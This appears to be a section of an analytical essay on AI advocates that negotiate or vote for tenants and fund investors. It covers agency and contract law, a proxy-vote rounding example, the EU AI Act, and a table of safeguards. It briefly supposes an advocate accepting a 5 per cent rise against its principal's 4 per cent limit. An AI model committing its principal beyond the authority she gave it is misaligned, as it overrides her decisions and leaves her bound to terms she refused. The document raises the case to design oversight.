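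### Whom the agreement binds

In law, an agent is normally a person who can make binding commitments for someone else. Software is not a person, so legislatures and courts have mostly treated it as its user's tool. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The UN Commission on International Trade Law took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). A person therefore can't escape a deal just because a program made it.

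The user of a program also cannot easily shift the blame onto it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice to a customer about fares, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tenant whose AI advocate misunderstands her would be in a similar position to that customer when dealing with the advocate's supplier, but she would be in the airline's position when dealing with her landlord, because the advocate was acting for her.

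Suppose her advocate accepts 5 per cent, although she had set a limit of 4. With a human agent, a private limit does not usually protect the principal if she has led the other side to believe that the agent could agree to more. If courts treat advocates the same way, the outcome will depend largely on the committee's rules. A landlord might well be able to rely on the 5 per cent if the rules allowed advocates to commit their households, but could hardly do so if every deal was provisional until each household approved it. Under the UN model law, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

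Courts have less experience with mistakes that come from the software itself. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. This test suits a program whose output follows directly from its code. But when a language model concedes 5 per cent in a negotiation, nobody has written that concession in advance, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count.

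A valid agreement generally binds only those who have joined it. Thirty-nine tenants can't change the fortieth tenant's lease by voting unless she has agreed to accept the result. The tenants also can't bind a landlord who stayed out of the negotiation.

No court appears to have decided whether the advocate's supplier owes the tenant a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, or whether she could recover the cost of a bad concession. She also can't assume that her interview is protected as a client's conversation with a lawyer normally is. If the landlord later sued her, he might try to obtain the transcript and find out what she could afford.

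### The example of shareholder votes

Companies have long let shareholders appoint someone else to vote for them. But many small investors own shares through a fund, whose manager casts the votes. Since 2021, large managers have begun letting investors choose among ready-made voting policies, such as one that gives priority to environmental issues. According to Fulay and colleagues, only 2 per cent of eligible investors signed up for a pilot by Vanguard, one of the largest managers.

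Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative for each investor, which would predict that person's vote on every proposal. The fund would then estimate its investors' support as

Σ *v*ᵢ*π*ᵢ.

Here *v*ᵢ is investor *i*'s share of the fund, and *π*ᵢ is the predicted probability that the investor supports the proposal. The fund could split its votes in proportion to this figure or cast them all with the majority. It could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up.

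Rounding each person's probability of support to a yes or no can reverse the result. Suppose one investor owns 60 per cent of a fund and has a 55 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. Two others each own 20 per cent and have a 10 per cent chance of supporting it. Weighting the probabilities by ownership gives estimated support of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 37 per cent. Rounding counts the first investor as a yes and the other two as noes, which raises support to 60 per cent. Investors would have to know whether the probabilities were rounded to hold anyone accountable for that choice.

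Shareholder voting has the advantage that a regulated manager would still cast the votes, so investors would know whom to blame. But Fulay and colleagues, who have not yet run an experiment, warn that the rules on a manager's duties to investors were written for human decisions and leave it unclear who is responsible when an algorithm misrepresents someone.

They also argue that small investors have little influence to lose, because so few of them vote now. That is persuasive for investors who set up a representative, but the 98 per cent who ignored a simple menu may ignore an interview too. If a fund then predicted their votes from their age and account history, it would be using digital twins, again without a mandate from the investors.

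### Whether the EU AI Act would apply

The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. One high-risk category covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The category excludes systems whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign.

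This category probably wouldn't cover a tenants' vote on rent, which is neither an election nor a referendum in the ordinary sense. Whether it would cover participatory budgeting is less clear. An advocate that recommended how to vote in a public referendum would come much closer, because its principal would read the recommendation. The supplier could reply that the advocate only follows her views and isn't intended to influence them. That claim would be hard to defend if the advocate also argued for a compromise, given how persuasive AI was in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

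The EU AI Act exempts some systems in its high-risk categories if they pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people. Building a model of someone's preferences probably counts as profiling. No court or regulator appears to have decided how these rules apply to personal advocates.

The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's separate bans on the most harmful kinds of manipulation, which Kapoor and colleagues mention as a possible defence against platform agents, do not depend on a system being in this category.

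### What the safeguards cost

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes safeguards for a related practice, governments' use of simulated populations to inform policy. Under these safeguards, the affected people would help design the simulation, and someone other than its commissioner would validate it. An identifiable person would answer for each important choice, and people would have a formal way to contest the result.

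Advocates partly meet the first condition, because real people set them up and correct them. But a tenant who ranks three texts that the landlord wrote has had no say in what they contain. Even if every advocate represented its household perfectly, the group might never discuss the option most tenants wanted, such as the landlord paying for the lift himself.

Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it and how people have used it. A tenants' committee could publish a similar one-page report naming the supplier, whoever chose the options and whoever hears complaints. It would be much quicker to read than a log of the negotiation.

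The table compares six safeguards that a committee could adopt.

| Safeguard | Main purpose | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratification | Stops deals that people haven't approved | Delay, and some attention from every household | A slanted report can still win approval |
| Limits on concessions | Protects what a person can't afford to lose | Blocks some good deals | Covers only what the person thought to limit |
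| Equal models for all | Stops richer people from buying better advocates | Less choice, and errors that everyone shares | People still differ in how well they instruct an advocate |
| Readable logs | Lets people find hidden concessions | Reading time and loss of privacy | A biased negotiation can look normal |
| Random checks against the principal | Measures how often advocates misread people | A few minutes for each person asked | Reveals little about any one advocate |
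| Advisory use first | Finds errors before they cost people money | A slower start | People may behave differently once the result counts |

Limits work best together with ratification. A program that blocks every rise above 4 per cent would block an offer of 4.2 per cent with no further rise for five years, which the tenant might prefer. With ratification, her advocate could bring her that offer without having the power to accept it.

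The committee can easily give everyone the same model if it pays for it, but it can't stop a tenant from asking a better model to write her advocate's instructions. Fixed interview questions and equal word limits would reduce that advantage.

In a random check, someone asks the tenant a question that her advocate has already answered for her. She has to answer before seeing the advocate's answer, which might sway her. Five such questions give little information about a single advocate. One that is right 80 per cent of the time would get all five right about 33 per cent of the time, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time would do so about 8 per cent of the time. Asking five questions in each of forty households would produce 200 comparisons, enough to estimate the advocates' overall accuracy to within about six percentage points if the answers are roughly independent.

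Advisory use would let the committee compare the advocates' deal with what tenants decide at an ordinary meeting. Luo and colleagues do not propose a trial period, but their demand for validation before consequential use supports one. However, when an advocate's decisions don't matter, people have little reason to check it, as Habermolt's low revision rate suggests, and little reason to cheat. A successful trial could therefore make the system look safer than it is.

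An advisory result can also gain more authority than anyone intended. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation's output enters the official record, later decision-makers may treat it as established fact. A landlord could similarly cite an advisory deal to tell a tribunal that forty households had found 4 per cent acceptable. The committee should agree in advance who may cite the result, and mark every copy as unapproved.

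The best combination of safeguards depends on the size of the group. Forty households can each approve a deal. A city of 100,000 people can't wait for everyone to answer, but it could estimate its advocates' accuracy by asking 200 randomly chosen residents one question each. An elected council could then make the final decision, so that residents who disliked the result could at least vote its members out.
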